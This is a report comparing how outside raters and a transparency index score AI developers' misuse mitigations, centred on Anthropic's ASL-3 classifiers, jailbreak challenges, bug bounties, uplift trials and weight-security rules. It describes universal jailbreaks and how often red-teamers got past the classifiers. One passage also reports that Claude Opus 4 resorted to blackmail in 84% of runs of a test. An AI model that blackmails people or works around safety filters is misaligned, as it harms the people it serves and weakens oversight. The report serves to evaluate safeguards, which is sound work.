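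In 2024, the two men also discussed the difficulty of giving companies credit for readiness. Stein-Perlman suggested that a company should get credit for a safeguard if it had implemented it, or had shown that it could and had a good plan to do so. That seems fair to a developer whose models aren't dangerous yet, but the adviser worried that companies could earn points just by saying they would act later. For security, he thought only a demonstration should count, and he couldn't think of any demonstration of future capacity that would fully convince him. His closest example was a company whose server for running models had withstood attacks by well-funded penetration testers, which would be reasonable evidence for part of its security.

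## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index credits disclosed mitigation tests

Stein-Perlman could check only the steps of a safety argument that a company had published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators and award a point for each one on which it has disclosed enough. A company earns points for mitigation tests by publishing the results, and the scorers don't judge whether those results are good.

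Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored thirteen companies, mostly on matters that have little to do with severe risks, such as training data, energy use and government contracts. IBM, which SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch don't rate, came first with 95 points. The average was about 41, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14. Only one of the 100 indicators directly concerns how well a company's mitigations work, and it has the same weight as each of the others, including the one for publishing an organisation chart.

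### The mitigation indicators in 2023, 2024 and 2025

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on a list of indicators, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reused that list. One group of indicators, called model mitigations, includes indicators for whether a company describes its mitigations and whether it demonstrates them.

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, leaving only nine unchanged, partly because the old ones had rewarded disclosures of little use. For instance, a company could get credit for describing a model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation." In the mitigation group, they replaced the indicators for description and demonstration with indicators for a list of mitigations and the risk each one addresses. They also added an indicator on theft of model weights and set a standard for letting outsiders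 reproduce a company's tests, which earlier editions had left unclear.

Four of the new group's five indicators cover post-training, the stage after the main training run when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Indicator | Wording in 2025 | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations taxonomy | "Are the post-training mitigations implemented when developing the model disclosed?" | A complete list, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk in this way |
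| Mitigations taxonomy mapped to risk taxonomy | Whether the company discloses "how the post-training mitigations map onto the taxonomy of risks" | The main risk that each mitigation addresses, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk |
| Mitigations efficacy | "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" | Results of risk tests before and after the mitigations, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk in this way |
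| External reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Whether the company discloses "code and prompts" with which outsiders can repeat its "evaluation of post-training mitigations" | Open-source code and prompts for all the results, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk |
| Model theft prevention measures | Whether the company discloses "the security measures used to prevent unauthorized copying" or "unauthorized public release of the model weights" | Specific measures, or a statement that there are none |

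The exemptions in the last column make sense in a transparency index, because a company that admits it has no safeguards has told the public something important. But they also have the odd result that a company that did nothing to reduce its model's risks or protect its weights, and said so, would earn all five points, one more than Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each earned.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the 2025 index had many new indicators, so the fall alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive. Some did stop disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

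### Points won and lost by six companies

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on each company that gives the disclosure, the score and the scorers' reason for each indicator. According to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and IBM. The index team prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI. The table gives the scores on the four post-training indicators.

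| Company | Model | List of mitigations | Mapping to risks | Efficacy | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned the efficacy point by comparing versions of its models trained to be helpful but not to refuse with the versions it planned to release. It tested both on biological risk questions and simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic earned the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, by comparing results with and without safeguards for harmful requests and for attempts to misuse Claude as an agent.

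Neither company tested every mitigation. Anthropic had no such results for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, but the scorers gave it the point because it had covered most of its mitigations. OpenAI named three mitigations, and the scorers acknowledged that its comparisons didn't measure the effect of two of them. The published rule doesn't specify how many mitigations a company must test, and the scorers seem to have been more lenient with OpenAI.

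Google lost the point because it compared one model version with another, as Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* explains. A new Gemini might give fewer harmful answers because of its safeguards or because of different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mitigations. Google also lost the mapping point because it described its risks and its mitigations without connecting them. It got the point for a complete list, although it wrote that its mitigations were "not limited to" those it named. Anthropic had lost a point on data processing partly because it introduced its methods with the word "including".

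IBM's efficacy point is the hardest to justify. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company states that it doesn't measure risk before applying its mitigations, because at that stage the model can't yet follow instructions and isn't suited to the usual tests. The scorers accepted this under the exemption for companies that don't mitigate risk in this way, but IBM does, by fine-tuning the model on example answers to address all seven risks on its list. IBM could probably measure the effect by training a version without the safety examples and comparing the two, much as OpenAI did. IBM repeated its answer under reproducibility and lost that point, because the exemption there covers only companies that don't mitigate risk at all.

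IBM, which has the highest score in the index's history, therefore has the efficacy point without having published any evidence of efficacy. It did disclose a numerical condition for releasing a model, which is unusual. The model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's set of hostile prompts covering seven kinds of harm. IBM's published results average 0.85, but they are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, an older model than the one in the index. IBM earned points for both the threshold and the results, and the scorers had no reason to ask whether 0.8 is high enough.

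Meta wrote that it applied "a range of techniques" in post-training, which the scorers found too vague to count as a list. xAI had named refusal training and filters as examples of what it might use, but Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* says these examples came from a draft framework meant only for future models, so they gave no information about Grok 3.

### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

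None of the six companies earned the reproducibility point. Anthropic said it keeps some tests private because publishing them could create safety risks and let the questions end up in training data. Google also cited safety and security. These are good reasons to withhold a test on biological weapons, where the prompts may be hazardous, but weaker reasons to withhold a test on insults. A company that released only the tests that are safe to publish would still get no point, because the indicator covers all the results.

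Outside testers who see the material in confidence can offer another check. The index has a separate indicator for outside evaluations before release, and Anthropic lost that point too because it named its testers but didn't disclose the terms on which they worked. IBM won the point by naming two firms that it paid to attack its models and explaining that they delivered the results directly to IBM. It also disclosed that it can choose not to publish its results on public leaderboards after seeing them. This might make a reader trust IBM's leaderboard results less, but the disclosure counted in IBM's favour.

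### When a filter counts as a mitigation

Meta also offered Llama Guard, a separate model that sorts prompts and answers into hazard categories so that developers can block dangerous content. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the scorers didn't count it as a post-training mitigation because it works on the main model's inputs and outputs after deployment. By that reasoning, the invented company's filter wouldn't count either.

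The scorers don't appear to have applied the same rule to Anthropic. Some of its before-and-after results compare Claude with and without classifiers that screen inputs and outputs while people use the model, and the scorers accepted them as evidence of efficacy. If they had been as lenient with Meta, it still wouldn't have earned the efficacy point, since it published no such comparison, but it might have earned the mapping point. Meta had matched Llama Guard to fourteen hazards, and the scorers rejected that mapping only because of the rule. If they had instead applied the rule to both companies, Anthropic might have lost its efficacy point.

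This is a problem for the index because filters are central to many companies' recent safety claims. A separate group of indicators covers downstream mitigations, such as defences that a company builds into its products or recommends to customers, but none of these indicators covers whether the defences work. On the strict reading, a company could publish excellent test results for its filter and earn no points for them.

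Two members of the team separately scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. This agreement doesn't show that they held every company to the same standard, because both scorers could have applied one standard to Meta and another to Anthropic.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. The team sent every company its initial scores, and the clarifications and corrections that followed raised the average by almost ten points. For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, the team also had an AI agent search for disclosures. On average, the agent found information that the human researchers had overlooked for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for 8. A company may therefore sometimes get a zero because nobody found the relevant document.

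### A point for a safeguard that fails

Suppose the invented company uses refusal training instead of a filter, so that its safeguard clearly belongs to post-training. Its model answers all 200 harmful test requests before the training and 80 afterwards. The safeguard therefore stops 60% of requests, but the company needs it to stop 95%. By the earlier formula, the residual risk is 20% × 0.4 = 8% a year, eight times what the company said it would accept. The company still earns the efficacy point if it publishes both results, while a competitor whose safeguard stops 99% of requests gets no point if it publishes nothing.

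CRFM's own example of a satisfactory disclosure has the same feature. The success rate of attacks seeking help with biological weapons falls from 62% to 12%, which is a large improvement but would still miss the invented company's target of 5%.

Publishing the failure is useful because other people can then judge it, which the index's scorers don't do. A member of the Future of Life Institute's panel could mark the company down. Stein-Perlman could point out that the company's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, as he did with capability tests. His analysis of ChatGPT Agent relied on failure rates that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and without them he could have said little about the model's refusals. SaferAI would ignore the result, since it looks only in frameworks and only for proof provided in advance.

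Requiring results from both before and after the mitigation also helps show when a test was easy. If the invented model had refused 195 of the 200 requests before any safety training, refusing 198 afterward would sound impressive but reveal very little about the training. A company could hide this by publishing only the second number.

In Anthropic's report, the evidence that counted towards its point on risk evaluation includes an unflattering finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. If scorers had deducted points for bad results, Anthropic could have protected its score by leaving that finding out.

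The index sometimes leads companies to publish more. In 2024, when Stanford CRFM first asked companies to submit reports, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The reports from that year, such as Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), mark which disclosures were new. But the method depends on companies agreeing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

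## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards as each rater treated them

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed such strong protection. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic science education obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic also published far more about its protections than other companies had about theirs, which gave the raters plenty of evidence to assess.

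### A target without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To meet the policy's seven criteria, the company must map the threats, build several layers of defence, have red teams attack them, fix weaknesses promptly, monitor how well the system works, vet any users who get a less restricted model, and apply the same standard when partners host its models. The red teaming has to demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy sets no pass mark for the red teaming because, according to a footnote, the right one depends on other factors, such as how quickly the company can fix a jailbreak.

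Anthropic therefore had to decide what "robust" meant. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that nobody can yet put a well-founded number on the risk of an AI-assisted attack. The company settled on a qualitative reading, which requires it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledges stricter readings, for instance that the standard requires a defence against every path, but rejects them as disproportionate.

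This interpretation is defensible, but Anthropic set it out in the same document in which it concluded that it had met the standard. "Significant" is also vague enough that the invented company could call a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests a significant obstacle, even though it needs one that blocks 95%.

### The layers

Anthropic's main concern is a non-expert who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would need what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field and still produces detailed, accurate answers. Before these safeguards, such jailbreaks were widely available for most AI models.

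The most important layer is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful material in real time. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and retrains its classifiers when it learns of a new attack. Users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can apply for an exemption, and staff vet each applicant individually. Claude also keeps its ordinary training to refuse harmful requests.

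The policy's threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic discloses in a footnote that the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. The company was considering extending them to some of the other kinds.

### The tests and their numbers

The largest human test was a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Anthropic reports that 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

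Jailbreaks also tended to make the answers worse. Graders gave points for specific details, and across the eight questions the jailbroken answers averaged about 4.8 points, against 7.0 for a model trained not to refuse. The jailbroken answers scored slightly better on one question, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unrestricted model's scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic admits that participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. This probably accounts for much of the gap.

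These results don't transfer easily to the safeguards on Opus 4. The classifiers in the challenge blocked questions about chemical weapons, while the deployed classifiers blocked questions about biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warns that they might be less robust.

For the release candidate, the company relied more on automated tests.

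| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreak methods (about 10,000 prompts) | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks on an early version of the classifiers, collected through the bug bounty | 98.3% |
| Material from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert virology questions | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

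The last two figures don't necessarily indicate failure, because the makers of both question sets left out the most hazardous material, and a well-aimed filter should let some of the rest through. The bug bounty result is the most informative, though it covers only attacks that someone had already found. The older classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, blocked 93.1% of the same material, so the new ones let through about a quarter as much.

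Anthropic also tested how fast it could respond. It divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it can take days.

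The last test, an uplift trial, bears most directly on residual risk because it measured how much a novice gains once the safeguards have failed. Anthropic asked 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had the protected model and an expert's working jailbreak. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

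That is encouraging, but a trial with eight people per group could easily miss a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

### Why Anthropic judged the safeguards sufficient

Anthropic argues that its safeguards are sufficient by going through seven ways an attacker might get help. The most important is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online. An attacker might instead discover a jailbreak alone, buy one, exploit a trusted user's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that someone else has circulated, or ask questions that look harmless. The company considers these other six unlikely. It predicts that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

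This is the closest the company comes to a KCI threshold, but it is a forecast, and Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at it. The share of days should depend on how often new public jailbreaks appear and how long each lasts:

share of days = jailbreaks per month × days until fixed / 30

If one new jailbreak appeared each month and took three to six days to fix, a jailbreak would be available about 10% to 20% of the time, which is the predicted range. Anthropic says a fix can often take between one and ten days. If each fix took ten days, a jailbreak would be available a third of the time, even with only one new jailbreak a month.

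Even if the forecast is right, an attacker would have an effective jailbreak on 36 to 73 days a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the attacker would use the model. Someone who needs the model's help after each failed experiment would repeatedly lose access, but someone who could collect a complete plan in an afternoon would need only one of those days. Based on advice from biosecurity experts, Anthropic thinks the first pattern is much more likely, but it says it can't be confident about the second. It provisionally left threats of the second kind out of its main analysis.

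Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards are weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than the ones it focused on. It reasonably doesn't identify those routes publicly, since doing so might help an attacker. But its policy requires a compelling case that it has mapped the threats sufficiently, and outsiders can't judge whether it made one because the details are internal. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the safeguards meet the standard.

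### What SaferAI and the transparency index credited

SaferAI based its marks for Anthropic's deployment measures (50% for definition, 25% for proof and 10% for third-party verification) only on version 2.2 of the policy, so the tests described above didn't affect them. In the policy, Anthropic promises a Safeguards Report with evidence that it has met the standard. It published a redacted version of that report about two months before SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. The Constitutional Classifiers, which are the basis for most of Anthropic's argument, don't appear in the policy.

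The scores are understandable if only the policy is considered. The policy commits Anthropic to red teaming but sets no standard for passing. It also provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Safeguards Report without checking whether the report's conclusion was right.

If SaferAI had counted the report and raised the mark for proof to 75%, Anthropic's deployment score would have risen from 40% to 60% and its overall score by about 0.9 points. The report might also have lowered Anthropic's 43% for monitoring, which came partly from the company's promise to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was acceptable. The report lists things Anthropic will watch, such as public jailbreaks and leaked credentials, but not the levels at which it would conclude that the safeguards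 had failed. Anthropic promises corrective action within 30 days of a material change, but describes its list of possible responses as examples, not commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counted test results, including some for the classifiers, towards Anthropic's efficacy point, but it would have given the same point if the classifiers had blocked half as much.

### What the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw

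Anthropic's flagship model was Claude Opus 4.7 when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index. The Risk Assessment sheet records Anthropic's conclusion that the model needs protections at least as strong as ASL-3. All the biological and chemical weapons tests on the sheet measure the model's capabilities, so a reviewer could learn from it that safeguards were necessary but not how well they worked.

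The institute's key findings mention the classifiers under Existential Safety, the domain about losing control of highly advanced AI. The institute calls them a constructive attempt, alongside OpenAI's call for new governance institutions and similar efforts at Google DeepMind and Meta, but reports that panelists judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". In the detailed results, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who used it to describe Anthropic's overall plan for mitigating existential risk and also called the plan sensible. This is not a verdict on whether the classifiers stop people from getting help with biological weapons, which is what Anthropic built them to do.

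The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, which would address the vagueness of "significant obstacles". One reviewer also observed that Anthropic had no independent audit of its safety evaluations.

### Stein-Perlman on misuse and on insiders

Stein-Perlman was the only rater who publicly assessed the argument itself. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered decent evidence but not a full safety case, though he gave Anthropic more of the credit. He didn't specify which steps failed, but the unexplained forecast about public jailbreaks and the undisclosed threat models are both good candidates.

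A reader, Kaj Sotala, added informal evidence that the classifiers were running. Claude had cut off an answer about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. Sotala guessed that a mention of genetically engineered characters had set off the filter.

Stein-Perlman objected more sharply on security. Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data that should eventually make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed. The company claimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Stein-Perlman thought this protection would be adequate for the models of the time if the claim was true.

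However, Anthropic had just loosened the standard it claimed to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders the security standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded everyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. Stein-Perlman called this dubious because the exclusion probably covers many employees, and many outside groups can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to those employees is also vulnerable to those groups. He presumed that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard.

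Anthropic gives a different reason in the policy's changelog. It says that its concern is large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's point about outsiders who work through an employee. It also fits poorly with the activation report, in which Anthropic warns that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access its threat model depends on, and lists coercion of employees among the routes it considered. Requiring a second person's approval partly addresses this, because one compromised account is then less likely to be enough to steal the weights. Stein-Perlman's guess about the motive fits the timing, but there is no direct evidence for it.

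SaferAI scored the policy after this change, but its method doesn't necessarily give a lower score for a narrower security standard. A rater has to compare successive versions of a policy to notice that a company changed a standard shortly before claiming to meet it.

### The published evidence and the five claims

The table compares what Anthropic published about its misuse safeguards with the five claims about the invented company's filter, and gives each rater's treatment.

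| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Stein-Perlman | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mitigation exists | Detailed description of the layers | Examined in the policy only: 50% for definition | Named the classifiers | Examined: a reasonable outline | Examined: point awarded |
| The company tested it | Human challenge, automated tests, uplift trial | Examined the promise to test, not the results | No published comment | Examined: decent evidence | Examined: point awarded |
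| It met a target | The company's judgement that the obstacles are significant | Examined in the policy only: 25% for proof | No published comment | Examined as part of the whole argument | Not examined |
| The target is low enough | Seven threats analysed, with one forecast | Examined in the policy only: 10% for linking thresholds to risk | Asked for quantitative thresholds | Examined: not a full safety case | Not examined |
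| Outsiders confirmed it | Outside testers took part, but no published outside verdict on sufficiency | Examined in the policy only: 10% | One reviewer noted the lack of an independent audit | No separate verdict | No point for outside evaluation, because the testers' terms were undisclosed |

Anthropic's evidence is strong for the first two claims. For the third, the target is a bigger problem than the results, because Anthropic interprets the target itself and so can hardly miss it. The fourth rests on expert judgement about how attackers behave, and evidence for the fifth is mostly missing. External testers attacked the classifiers and auditors reviewed the initial design of the security controls, but none of them published a conclusion about whether the safeguards as a whole were enough.

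### Sufficiency under version 3 of the policy

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also changed what it has to show about its safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy had committed the company to safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the requirement that safeguards be sufficient is now mostly in the second category. For models that could help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

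Anthropic does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. This is easier to check than "significant obstacles", because the company can run old and new classifiers against the same attacks, as it did when it compared 93.1% with 98.3%. But the benchmark is the company's own earlier work, not a level of risk. If attackers become more skilled or the model more dangerous, classifiers exactly as robust as those of May 2025 will leave more risk.

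The new policy also covers less. GovAI points out that it drops radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic no longer thinks they are likely to lead to a catastrophe. It also drops the promised "affirmative case" about misaligned models, and instead recommends that the industry make a strong argument of that kind at a higher threshold. This change could lower Anthropic's score from SaferAI, which gives marks for plans and evidence on assurance processes.

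Anthropic no longer specifies lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue. It presents the evidence for its own models in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic says these will discuss how effective its mitigations are, estimate the absolute risk remaining from each threat, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy. Outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

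Raters who look only at frameworks will therefore find less in the policy about whether safeguards are sufficient, even if Anthropic publishes more about this elsewhere. Under its present method, SaferAI can score the promise to write Risk Reports but not the reports' contents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can use the reports. They suit Stein-Perlman's method particularly well, since each should contain an argument he could critique, but he last updated his sites before the first report appeared.

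The new format also makes it easier for a company to be candid. According to GovAI, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Now Anthropic can report a high risk and still release the model. Suppose the invented company's filter blocks only 93% of harmful requests, which leaves a risk of 1.4% a year. Under its original commitment to stay within 1%, the company would have to withhold the model. Under rules like those of version 3, it could publish the 1.4% figure, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and release the model. A rater who scores disclosure would have to give the company credit for publishing the figure, but one who scores sufficiency would first have to decide whether the 1% limit still applies.

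## Where the raters disagree and why

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch all rank Anthropic first among the five companies in the table below, but they disagree about the order of the other four. The figures come from Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch. The last column has the final scores Stein-Perlman published before he stopped maintaining his site.

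| Company | SaferAI overall (2025 frameworks) | SaferAI risk treatment (2025 frameworks) | SaferAI deployment proof (2025 frameworks) | Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks (June 2026) | AI Lab Watch overall (July 2025) | AI Lab Watch misuse prevention (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 25% | B- | 27% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 25% | C+ | 17% | 9% |
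| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 25% | C | 21% | 4% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 25% | C- | 5% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 10% | D | 3% | 1% |

The oldest column is almost eleven months older than the newest, so some of the differences may come from changes at the companies. For example, the institute lists a more detailed framework among Meta's recent improvements, and that framework probably came out too late for Stein-Perlman to consider.

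### Meta and Google DeepMind

The best-known disagreement is about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, at 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch has Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's scores as 20% and 5%. (The 21% in the table is from July 2025. Google DeepMind's score for safety research fell from 56% to 52% by September, which would bring its total down to about 20%.)

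Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework commits the company more clearly to modelling risks and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind's more often leaves the company free to decide. AI Lab Watch also gives credit for things outside the frameworks, such as published safety research.

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings comes from risk analysis, where it scored 27% to Google DeepMind's 21%, and from smaller leads on risk identification and governance. It trails by 20% to 27% on risk treatment, the dimension that covers mitigations. Meta gained part of its advantage by describing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Such descriptions aren't evidence that any safeguard works, but Meta scored 75% for them,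 while Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI is also too small to mean much. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% for governance in their results but 39% in their discussion. With the higher score, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place overall. Google DeepMind's governance score also differs, from 11% in the results to 12% in the discussion.

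Little of the 16-point gap on AI Lab Watch comes from mitigations either. Under the site's weights, risk assessment accounts for about 7.6 points and safety research for 3.9. The three categories about mitigations (scheming, misuse and extreme security) account for only 2.3.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also disagree about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI puts OpenAI 13 points ahead, while AI Lab Watch puts it 4 points behind. Nearly half of SaferAI's gap comes from governance. Google DeepMind leads on AI Lab Watch mainly because of its safety research and planning, though it is slightly behind OpenAI on misuse prevention.

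### Closer agreement about mitigations

On risk treatment alone, SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades for Safety Frameworks give the same order, and so do AI Lab Watch's final scores for misuse prevention, except that xAI is one point above Meta. The institute's winter grades did not match SaferAI's order, because the top three companies were tied and so were Meta and xAI.

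A company can rank high on risk treatment without having better proof that its safeguards work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored 25% for deployment proof, although their risk treatment scores range from 20% to 41%. Half of the risk treatment score is for monitoring and transparency, including how a company tests its models' capabilities. The other half is for the mitigations themselves, where Stelling and colleagues' marks work out at about 37% for OpenAI and 32% for Anthropic. Anthropic is ahead on risk treatment overall because it does better on monitoring. For example, only Anthropic said how often it would retest its models in terms of both time and growth in computing power.

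The raters disagree mostly about how much to value governance, research and risk assessment. They broadly agree on which companies have better mitigation plans, and SaferAI gives the four leading companies the same score for proof that their deployment mitigations work.

The remaining differences come from four choices every rater has to make: what to rate, what to count as sufficient, what to do when evidence is missing, and how to combine the scores.

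### Policy text, practice, arguments and disclosure

SaferAI rates the text of policies, the Future of Life Institute rates both policy and practice, Stein-Perlman rates arguments, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index rates disclosure.

xAI's scores depend heavily on this choice. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the leading published risk model in the industry. Largely as a result, xAI scored 22% for risk identification, level with Google DeepMind. Someone rating xAI's argument would ask whether its safeguards reliably interrupt any of the five steps, and on risk treatment, where SaferAI looks for the safeguards, xAI scored 5%.

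The same choice affects judgements about whether staff can report a failing safeguard. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for Governance and Accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. It says only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Both raters could be right, since a company can promise protection in its framework without publishing the policy that would provide it.

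Stelling and colleagues give another example of how far a company's practice can differ from its written framework. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 removed. Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Someone who read only the final framework would see that it lacked thresholds, but not that xAI had released a model that exceeded those it had proposed.

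### Different standards of sufficiency

The raters hardly disagree about the facts of Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels, but they judged it differently. SaferAI gave the company 75% for describing its containment thresholds and 50% for quantifying them, which were some of the highest marks it gave on those two criteria. A reviewer on the institute's panel also gave the company credit for the mapping to RAND's levels. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, thought the security level was too low.

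SaferAI and the institute's reviewer gave credit for a clear standard, while Stein-Perlman asked whether meeting it would stop the attackers he worried about. That depends on who would try to steal the model and what they would do with it, and writing a clear framework doesn't settle either question.

The gap is wider for OpenAI. SaferAI scored OpenAI's containment measures at 40% because the company describes in detail what it requires for models at the lower of its two danger levels. AI Lab Watch, which judges security against the world's most capable hackers, gave OpenAI 0%.

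Raters also have to decide whether safeguards should be sufficient in absolute terms or only relative to what else is available. Meta's threshold, in the version SaferAI scored, applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. If another company had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might not meet the threshold, even though it would give attackers a second source of help. Stelling and colleagues object to this, but still gave Meta 50%, the joint highest mark, for its policy of stopping development when mitigations fall short. One reviewer on the institute's panel complained that developers in general don't apply their rules strictly when competitors have weaker ones.

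### What raters do when evidence is missing

A company that publishes nothing about a safeguard may have a poor safeguard or may just be secretive. The Future of Life Institute admits that it finds the two cases hard to tell apart.

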